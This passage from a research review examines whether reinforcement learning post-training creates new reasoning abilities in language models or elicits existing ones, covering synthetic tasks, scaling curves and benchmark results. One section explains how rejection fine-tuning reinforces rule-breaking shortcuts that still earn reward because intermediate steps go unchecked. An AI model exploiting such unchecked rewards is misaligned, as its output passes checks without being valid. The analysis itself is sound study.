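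Where the two models differed, the trained model's choices also led to higher accuracy than the base model's top choices (18.4% compared with 14.7%). The base model tends to have low confidence roughly where training matters. A small classifier that used only the base model's confidence found 90% of the places where the models' predictions differed most, and a little over half of the places it flagged were correct. Much of what training added on these problems was a better choice of what to write where the base model's confidence was low.

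The base model could have produced any one of the borrowed tokens by chance, as someone who holds the elicitation view can point out. But a solution may depend on many good choices in a row, and training can make the whole sequence far more likely, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step task.

The borrowed tokens also complicate the comparisons at large k. With 256 attempts, the 4B base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, a difference of about 6 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). The base model with borrowed tokens led the plain base model by about as much, but that interval just includes zero. The trained model's token choices were therefore more useful than its score at 256 attempts suggests, probably because its responses had become so similar. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that training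 created solutions the base model couldn't reach.

### Rewards that contain no information

As Wang and colleagues describe it, *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that even randomly assigned rewards can improve reasoning in some models, by promoting behaviour those models had learned in pretraining. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a model can't learn mathematics from them.

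Training with random rewards can raise a model's score, which is a good reason to distrust a rising score as evidence of new ability. But this happens only in some models, and it doesn't show that correct rewards add nothing further. Random rewards are most useful as a control, because researchers can compare the gain they produce with the gain from correct rewards.

Some early gains also come just from better formatting. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required the answer to appear in a particular wrapper. After a short run, the model's score under that rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they counted right answers with or without the wrapper, the score rose from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one case, the model before this training had correctly worked out that the answer was 7 and failed only because it left out the wrapper.

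The researchers then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into features people can often interpret. The features that training had strengthened most were active at paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and the edges of formulas. Adding these features to the base model reproduced most of the gain, around 80% by their account. Most of that gain was in the wrapper, so the figure is weak evidence about reasoning. Adding features that the model needed for arithmetic recovered only about 6 of 34 points.

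### Choosing between strategies the model already has

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums.

Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second, though either method can solve both if the model does extra algebra when using the less suited one.

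In one study, researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture. All three models got about 80% of short problems right. The researchers then trained each model with GRPO on longer problems, with six to nine operations. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95%.

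At first, the mixed model picked a method at random. During reinforcement learning, it came to use the forward method on the first kind of problem and the backward method on the second. The single-method models had only one method each, and the researchers saw no new method emerge in any run.

This strongly supports the elicitation view of reinforcement learning, at least in this setting. It supports the view that post-training as a whole adds nothing much more weakly, because the model learned both methods from 2,048 examples during supervised fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues similarly distinguished reinforcement learning from distillation, which they found could add knowledge. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the existing methods more reliable on longer problems, although choosing the right method accounted for more of the improvement.

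Small models and short training limit how far any of these results extend. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 500 to 1,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues used their model with 4 billion parameters after 460 steps. Most of the tests were in mathematics and none gave the model tools, so they provide little evidence about an agent that spends hours on a software project.

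Longer training changed the result in at least one case. Du and colleagues' short run barely affected the score that ignored formatting, but when they continued the run for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, that score reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in the same comparison.

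## Experiments in which training yields solutions the base model does not find

To show that training added a solution, researchers must show that the base model lacked it, which is hard with ordinary language models. *ProRL* (2025) applied prolonged reinforcement learning to such models. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* argued that the trained models could solve some problems that the base models could not, even with extensive sampling.

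Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) point out in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that nobody fully knows what is in the web text developers use for pretraining, so nobody can tell which skills a model already had. A base model that fails a problem hundreds of times may have read many similar solutions and just rarely use the method. This objection also applies to ProRL, which used ordinary models. It is much weaker when researchers write the pretraining data themselves, but they then have to work with small models and artificial tasks.

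### A language with known rules

Abdulsalam and colleagues invented a small formal language and pretrained a 12-layer model only on it. The language has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one to three strings, and no two letters share a string. For example, "a" expands to "qs", "q" to "nd" or "imr", and "s" to "iq", "bb" or "fflgj". A contraction reverses an expansion, for example by replacing "nd" with "q".

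In pretraining, the model was trained on chains of random expansions and contractions, one step at a time and with no goal. In post-training, it was given a string expanded from a single letter and had to contract it back to that letter. The reward was 1 if the attempt followed the required format and ended with the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether each step obeyed the rules.

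Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens, enough for the shortest step-by-step solution at level 1. Each higher level needs one more step, so a level 5 solution is four steps too long. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the test had 16 new problems at each of the five levels. The table shows the share of problems that the pretrained model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
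|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates only its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved results faster at first, but its gains levelled off while GRPO kept improving results. The gap between the two methods was largest at the hardest levels.

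### How several steps become one

Take the string "ndiq". With single steps, the model needs three contractions:

1. "nd" becomes "q", which leaves "qiq".
2. "iq" becomes "s", which leaves "qs".
3. "qs" becomes "a".

A model can shorten this by going from "qiq" straight to "a", which merges steps 2 and 3. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro contraction. It can also go from "ndiq" straight to "qs" by doing steps 1 and 2 at once, since neither depends on the other. Both shortcuts are valid because the ordinary rules lead to the same result. The pretraining data contained neither kind of merged step.

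Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify each step the model wrote. Early in the GRPO run, successful attempts consisted mostly of single contractions. Macro contractions became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook single ones at about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had used earlier in training, so it had built up a stock of reusable shortcuts.

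The pretrained model produced no successes for GRPO to reinforce at levels 4 and 5. But it sometimes solved easier problems, and the shortcuts it learned from them also worked on longer strings.

The pretrained model gave each shortcut a small probability, as it does every possible output. But within 1,024 attempts, it never put together a complete solution to any of the 32 hardest problems.

### Why rejection fine-tuning copies bad shortcuts

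A model can also invent shortcuts that break the rules, and some attempts that use them still count as successful because the reward doesn't depend on the intermediate steps. Rejection fine-tuning produced many of these invalid steps, but they stayed rare with GRPO.

Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. A valid shortcut appears in three successes and one failure, for a total of +2, so GRPO makes it more likely. An invalid shortcut appears in two successes and three failures, for a total of −1, so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including the three uses of the valid shortcut and the two uses of the invalid one.

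In general, if n of G attempts succeed, and a feature appears in k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures, the direction of GRPO's push depends on the sign of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

GRPO therefore reinforces a feature only if it is more common among the successes than among the failures. This calculation leaves out clipping and the penalty for drift. With unlimited attempts and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would push the model in the same direction as GRPO. But in the experiment each group had only four attempts, and rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate whatever those few successes happened to contain.

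The comparison is fair because both methods used the same problems, group size, optimizer and penalty for drift. Differences in data therefore can't explain the gap.

### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, choosing evenly among them gives the contraction a 25% chance, while a weight of 4 raises that to 57%. With a low weight, the later GRPO run never reliably developed shortcuts. With higher weights, it developed more shortcuts and developed them sooner.

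A higher weight adds contractions and makes them more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers made a dataset with about as many contractions as one of the higher-weight datasets but fewer in a row. The model trained on it developed few shortcuts, even though it had learned the individual rules. Evidently, it had to be trained on sustained sequences of contractions before reinforcement learning could compress them.

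### The same test with Qwen3-4B

Shortcuts in the invented language are fixed strings, so the model might have memorised the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on Boolean circuits. These combine true and false values through gates such as XOR, which outputs true when its two inputs differ. B XOR B is always false, and A XOR false equals A. A model that can apply both rules can simplify A XOR (B XOR B) to A in two steps, or combine them into a single step.

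The researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens, then used SFT to teach the model what each gate does and how to remove one gate at a time. They then trained the model with GRPO, limiting each attempt to 128 tokens. The test had 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit this limit and 160 whose solutions were one to four lines too long.

After SFT, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit, but it rarely solved the longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved the following numbers within 16 attempts:

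| Lines over the limit | Circuits solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 |

A program checked every line, and all of these solutions were valid throughout. Each used at least one merged step.

The model had also learned more than fixed strings, since the variable names changed from problem to problem. The training problems required two kinds of merged step, and the model applied the first correctly in all 20 test circuits where it was useful and the second in all 22. It also simplified X OR (Y XOR Y) to X in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required that step. It did not simplify (X AND Y) OR X to X in any of the 11 circuits where this was possible. The skill therefore carried over to a similar simplification, in which part of the circuit again reduces to a constant, but not to a different kind.

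Whether a solution counts as new here depends heavily on the token limit. Before GRPO, the model solved nearly every circuit whose solution fit within the limit, so with a higher limit it would probably have solved many of the longer ones using single steps. GRPO taught it to do the same work in fewer tokens. That is a gain in ability if ability means what a model can do within a fixed token limit, but it is a weaker claim than solving a problem the model could not solve at any length. The invented language gives somewhat stronger evidence, because the pretrained model failed six of the 16 level 1 problems even though their solutions fit within the limit.

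### Learning to combine f and g

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that knows two operations can learn to apply one after the other. They used functions that transform strings, with uninformative names such as func_16. If func_16 reverses a string and func_2 repeats it a given number of times, then func_2(func_16("tea"), 3) is "aetaetaet".

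Leon Ericsson's blog post of the same name, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), describes the procedure. The model first learned each function separately by rejection fine-tuning, with the function's definition in the prompt. Later prompts left out the definitions, so the model had to remember what each function did. Level 1 problems used one function, level 2 problems put one function inside another, and higher levels nested functions more deeply.

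Reinforcement learning on level 1 problems alone did not teach the model to combine functions. When training also included level 2 problems, accuracy rose sharply, even at levels deeper than any in training. Rejection fine-tuning on combined problems did not produce this generalisation. Yuan and colleagues also found that the skill carried over to Countdown, but only if the model had already learned that game's basic operations.

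When given many attempts, the model without reinforcement learning caught up at level 1 and, to a lesser degree, at level 2, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. From level 3 upwards, the model with reinforcement learning stayed well ahead. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no new skills because they tested tasks the base model could already do.

Other work also indicates that training has to include combinations of skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models seldom solved problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

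Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the experiment by Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, whose training data probably included nested functions in ordinary program code. Pretraining can't have included the particular functions used in the experiment, but it may well have taught the model the general method of working from the inside out.

### New patterns in Countdown

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown puzzles to distinguish longer solutions from solutions with a new structure. Replacing the numbers in a solution with letters gives its pattern, so 8/2 + 3 has the pattern A/B + C. The researchers removed this pattern and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles, then trained Qwen2.5 models on the rest with GRPO.

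The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the missing patterns anyway, first in three-number puzzles and then in four-number ones. In another run that included all the patterns, models trained on three- and four-number puzzles also improved on longer ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

However, the base model could already write all the missing patterns, but rarely used them on the puzzles they would solve, even with 512 times the training budget. Training therefore seems to have taught the model when to use them, which is close to the selection between known methods that Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed. The gap between the missing patterns and those in training was also probably small, since similar patterns such as A/B − C presumably stayed in the training puzzles.

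The models had the most trouble with solutions that put the complicated part last. In A/(B − C/D), the model has to write "A/" before working out what to divide by. The table shows how often the models' answers were correct when they used division as the main operation on four numbers.

| Structure | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | 88% | 91% |
| Three numbers, then one | 77% | 83% |
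| One number, then three | 61% | 80% |

### When no complete solution ever appears

Krishnamurthy and colleagues report a result that they describe as in tension with the findings on f and g. Their model could solve individual problems in arithmetic modulo 11. When they applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five such problems, the model improved substantially if its supervised fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains, and otherwise did not improve.

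Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile such results, based on two measurements of a model before reinforcement learning. One is how often it produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, and the other is how well it performs each required skill separately. Together they distinguish three situations:

- In amplification, the model already has the skills and sometimes produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes those solutions common.
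- A composition-limited model has the skills but rarely or never puts them together. Reinforcement learning works only if it sometimes succeeds by chance, and otherwise the model needs examples of combinations or rewards for partial progress.
- An acquisition-limited model lacks at least one of the skills, so it probably needs SFT or mid-training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping round after 9. Applying F to 48210 gives 82104, and applying G to that gives 12104. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

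Three small models went through SFT on different examples, then the same GRPO training. The table shows the share of 150 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, before and after GRPO.

| SFT examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 9% → 55% | 2% → 24% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% |
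| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 7% → 32% | 63% → 99% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 53% → 97% | 99% → 100% |

After SFT on F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the test problems. GRPO then did not improve the two Qwen models. With 100 combined examples, GRPO had successful attempts to reinforce, and the scores rose.

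Qu found an explanation in the training logs for Gemma's apparent exception to the rule. Before GRPO, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, but it was evidently enough for learning to start.

The measure of separate skills is less convincing. Models trained on F and then on 300 combinations still scored about zero when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly inside complete solutions. Testing a skill in isolation can therefore miss that the model has it. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show this measure predicts anything beyond how often complete solutions appear.

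The same account may explain the conflict over f and g. A model might sometimes solve a problem with two functions by chance, because the problem is short, but it may never solve a chain of three to five problems. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Practice at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested how hard the training problems should be. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations, then ran GRPO on problems from one of several difficulty ranges. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out the lucky guesses that make pass@k hard to interpret on the AIME.

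On problems of two to ten operations, GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128, whatever the training range, as the elicitation view predicts. On longer problems, the result depended on the training data. Problems of 11 to 14 operations were hard for the pretrained model, but it could still solve some of them in 128 attempts. Training on problems of this length raised pass@128 both on new problems of the same length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model almost always failed. Zhang, Neubig and Yue reported gains of up to 42%.

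They call this range the model's edge of competence, and conclude that training on much easier or much harder problems doesn't extend what the model can solve. This is largely because GRPO needs groups that contain both successes and failures. They recommend training on problems the model fails in one attempt but solves when given many, and choosing new ones as it improves.

The model also needed some exposure to a subject during pretraining. The researchers wrote the same kinds of problem about different subjects, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When a subject made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, GRPO did not teach the model to solve problems about it. When the subject made up 1% of the data, all of it in the simplest problems, which took two operations, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations about that subject.

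### Mid-training as preparation

Mid-training can supply the occasional successes that reinforcement learning may need. Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training (further next-token training) and reinforcement learning with GRPO, both on problems of 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, a mixture beat GRPO alone by 10.8%. Spending 20% of the budget on GRPO gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of 11 to 14 operations, while 80% was better for problems of 15 to 20.

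This fits the experiment in which Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on text full of backtracking and checking, after which Llama learned as well as Qwen. Qu concludes that developers should judge mid-training by how much a model can learn afterwards, as well as by its immediate score. It is also hard to tell which training stage deserves credit for a new solution that reinforcement learning yields, because the stage before may have made the solution just likely enough to find.

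### Reinforcement learning with and without SFT

The order of the training stages may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained some checkpoints with GRPO alone and others with SFT followed by GRPO.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs on such early checkpoints failed to improve. It also raised pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and GRPO then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that GRPO widens the range of problems a base model solves, and that SFT causes the narrowing found in other studies. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the training questions refines them instead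 of searching for others.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The narrowing is relative to the model after SFT, and from about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, the two routes ended with similar pass@32 scores on GSM8K. Thirty-two attempts is also few for this question, since the base models in the other Zhang team's AIME comparison needed more than 128 to catch up with the trained models. Those trained models had gone straight to GRPO, so skipping SFT doesn't guarantee a lasting lead.

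SFT alone gave a higher pass@32 than GRPO when the SFT data had about 23 solutions to each problem instead of one. On the harder MATH problems, GRPO worked less well, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased GRPO's benefit much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

Bansal and colleagues also combined SFT and GRPO by averaging their updates at every step. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but somewhat reduced single-attempt accuracy.

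### What failure in 1,024 attempts means

If a model fails one problem 1,024 times, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. The model failed all 32,768 attempts at the 32 hardest problems in the invented language, so if those problems were equally hard, its success rate on them would be below about one in 11,000 at the same confidence level. A rate of one in 100,000 is still quite possible, because it would produce no success in that many attempts 72% of the time. At that rate, a user would need about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of solving a given problem.

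A model that scores 0% before training can still have just enough ability for reinforcement learning to build on. Gemma, for example, solved six training problems. If its success rate was six in 128,000, there would be a 64% chance that all 9,600 attempts on Qu's test failed.

Synthetic tasks also make new combinations unusually easy to recognise, because the researchers decide in advance what the basic skills are. A proof or a software project can be broken into steps in many ways, and nobody has a complete list of the skills that a commercial model learned from the web. The models in these experiments range from a 12-layer network to one with about 8 billion parameters, and their training was short by commercial standards. Larger models may already have learned more of the combinations, which would leave less for training to add, or they may be able to build much longer ones from the skills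 they have.

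## How large the gains are, what they cost and where they carry over

Many of the experiments so far used small models that had little earlier post-training and therefore plenty of room to improve. Large models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning are harder to improve.

### Training a finished model further

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried this with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores for K3, the further-trained version (SWE-2) and Cognition's previous model (SWE-1.7).

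| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain over K3 in points | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 | 57.9% |

SWE-2 improves on K3 by a similar number of points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench 4, but the two gains differ in importance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the failure rate fell from 11.7% to 7.2%, so training removed more than a third of the failures. On Terminal-Bench 4, training closed only about a sixth of the gap between K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

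The first column helps separate the effect of training from that of a better starting model. On DeepSWE, SWE-2 is 35 points ahead of SWE-1.7, but K3 was already 31 points ahead before Cognition trained it into SWE-2. On FrontierCode, K3 accounts for 2 points of SWE-2's 8-point lead and Cognition's training for the other 6.

These are the company's own figures for a product it sells, and Cognition also created FrontierCode. That benchmark has 100 tasks, so a gain of 5.8 points equals about six tasks. Chance alone is unlikely to explain gains on all four tests, but independent runs would be better evidence. For comparison, Surge AI's experiment with a weaker Kimi model produced gains of 5 to 20 points.

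K3's scores already include the effect of Moonshot's own post-training. *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's report, describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and evaluation, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. It then distilled the teachers into one model. The SWE-2 comparison starts from the finished K3, so it can't show how much Moonshot's post-training added.

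Cognition trained every effort level in a single run instead, with the reward

R = S − λₑC

Here S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, C is the attempt's cost, and λₑ is the penalty per dollar at effort level e. Cognition set each penalty to match how quickly K3's score rose with cost at that level. If another dollar per task would raise K3's success rate by 4 points at medium effort, a penalty of 0.04 per dollar cancels that benefit, so the model gains nothing by just spending a little more or less. It can raise its reward only by solving more tasks at the same cost or the same tasks at a lower cost.

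Cognition says this reward helped make the model's behaviour more efficient. The company also used three times as many training environments as it had for SWE-1.7 and made its checks stricter, so it is unclear how much the reward formula contributed.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how such gains grow as a run gets longer. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models, mostly on mathematics, and regularly tested them on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. After an early phase, the average success rate R followed a curve that rises quickly and then flattens:

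R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the amount of computing used so far, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The fitted values were 64.5% for A, 10,909 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1.70 for B. Putting these into the formula gives the share of the eventual gain reached by each stage.

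| GPU-hours | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28% |
| 12,500 | 56% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The last doubling of compute used 50,000 GPU-hours and yielded about 5% of the total gain. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of this run and correctly predicted the second half. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse when fitted to the same data, implying that the model would eventually solve every problem.

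The ceiling depends on the combination of model, data and training method. Raising the limit on response length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%, but the model then needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to the ceiling. A larger model had a ceiling of 71.0% and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of its RL compute. In one comparison, just calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

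A run may stop improving because of a rounding error or a tight token limit, so a plateau doesn't necessarily mean the base model has reached its limit. The curve also describes average success on problems like those in training, so it doesn't distinguish a model that has become more reliable from one that solves problems it never solved before.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the forecasts on other kinds of task (this is not the Cheng team that taught Qwen3 models to use an interpreter). They trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, fitted two curves to its scores, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. One was the curve with a ceiling, and the other was a simpler curve in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. After that, a model trained only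 on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler curve, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics and much less so for coding and planning.

### What pretraining does for the curve

Khatri and colleagues held the pretrained model fixed in most comparisons. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining as well as post-training. They used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran GRPO on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move right.

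Models that better predicted moves in human games after pretraining scored higher on puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning (RL). At the largest amount of RL, models with lower prediction error almost always had higher puzzle scores (a rank correlation of −0.99). Models pretrained on more games also gained more points from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Shen and colleagues combined these results into a formula for dividing a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million parameters and a larger budget. Small budgets should go mostly to pretraining, because a weak model gains little from reinforcement learning. Once the model is strong enough, more pretraining brings diminishing returns.

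That advice holds for single-attempt scores. With 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models and sometimes hurt them slightly. More pretraining was often a better use of the same compute. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning moved correct moves with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves the model already preferred. A move with a 4% chance would turn up at least once in eight attempts 28% of the time, so promoting it may well count as elicitation.

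The researchers found the same two patterns in a language model with 1 billion parameters, using mathematical text and 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. They didn't test whether the 20–28% range applies to language models, including those thousands of times larger.

### What developers disclose

Few developers publish the share of compute they spend on post-training. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Later in 2025, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining, which is still only about a tenth of the combined total.

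Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish such shares for their models. OpenAI has said that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, but neither amount is known. The SemiAnalysis estimate of 55% for late 2026 covers all computing at two companies, so it isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's figures for single models.

### Expressing a gain as extra pretraining

A five-point gain on one benchmark may be harder to achieve than a twenty-point gain on another, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain", in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique.

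Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A post-training method that adds 5 points then improves the score as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. One that adds 15 points is equivalent to multiplying it by about 32. If the method uses 1% as much compute as the original pretraining, it achieves either gain with far less compute than additional pretraining would need.

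Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. The survey also covered better prompts and programs built around a model, so its estimates are not for post-training alone. Davidson and colleagues ran no new experiments, and their estimates are for models that are now several generations old.

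The unit has limits even with good data. If extra pretraining hardly improves a score, a small gain from post-training looks enormous, and if pretraining could never supply the improvement, as when a search tool looks up today's share prices, the factor is infinite. A larger pretraining run would also improve many other abilities that a single benchmark doesn't measure. In the chess results, the value of reinforcement learning compared with pretraining also depended on whether the model had one attempt or sixteen. Calculating the factor for SWE-2 would require scores for versions of K3 with different amounts of pretraining but the same post-training.

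### One bit at the end of a long attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning could still become very expensive as tasks get longer. In pretraining, the model gets a correct next token to learn from at every position in the text. In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, it may write thousands or millions of tokens and then be told only whether the attempt succeeded.

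That is at most one bit. If the chance of success is q, the average information in the result is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord estimated that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The problem gets worse as attempts grow from minutes to days, because each attempt takes more computation but the reward provides no more information.

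The arithmetic correctly limits how much information the rewards contain, but a model may not need much. Counting only whether each answer was right, the rewards for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts contained at most about two thirds of a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose fivefold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a program of only 545 bytes to get a pretrained model to do school mathematics. A small amount of information can have a large effect when it selects among abilities the model already has. Much of the information in pretraining text, by contrast, concerns details such as wording that have little to do with solving problems.

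If this reply is correct, Ord's argument is strongest for knowledge the base model lacks. A pass/fail reward would work very badly for teaching a model the contents of a chemistry handbook, but it is less clear that it would work badly for teaching a model to check its units.

Developers can also get more information out of each attempt. With 12 separate checks, as in one of the Surge AI examples, a reward based on the share passed has 13 possible values and can carry up to 3.7 bits of information. In distillation, the student can learn from a teacher's probabilities at every token. K3's developers used both approaches, first training the nine teachers with rewards and then using distillation to pass on what the teachers had learned.

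These methods make training more efficient, but it still becomes less efficient as attempts get longer. A partial score at the end of a three-day attempt still provides only a few bits of information, and someone has to write the checks. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, longer responses slowed early progress but raised the highest performance that training could reach.

### Gains outside the training subject

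Whether a training run is worth its cost also depends on how many abilities it improves. Developers can afford a very expensive run on mathematics if it also makes the model better at law and medicine, but the same gain is much less useful if every subject needs its own run.

Comparisons of open models from 2025 suggested that the gains carry over unevenly. Reinforcement learning brought large improvements on tasks similar to the training data, but these could disappear on tasks that required a different kind of reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues cite experiments by Huan and colleagues, also from 2025, in which training on mathematics improved performance in other domains and reinforcement learning preserved existing abilities better than supervised fine-tuning.

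Newer experiments by Cheng and colleagues help explain how both results could occur. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Gemma had already been post-trained and Qwen had not, which may explain part of the difference. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data improved its programming, but not its performance on every other task.

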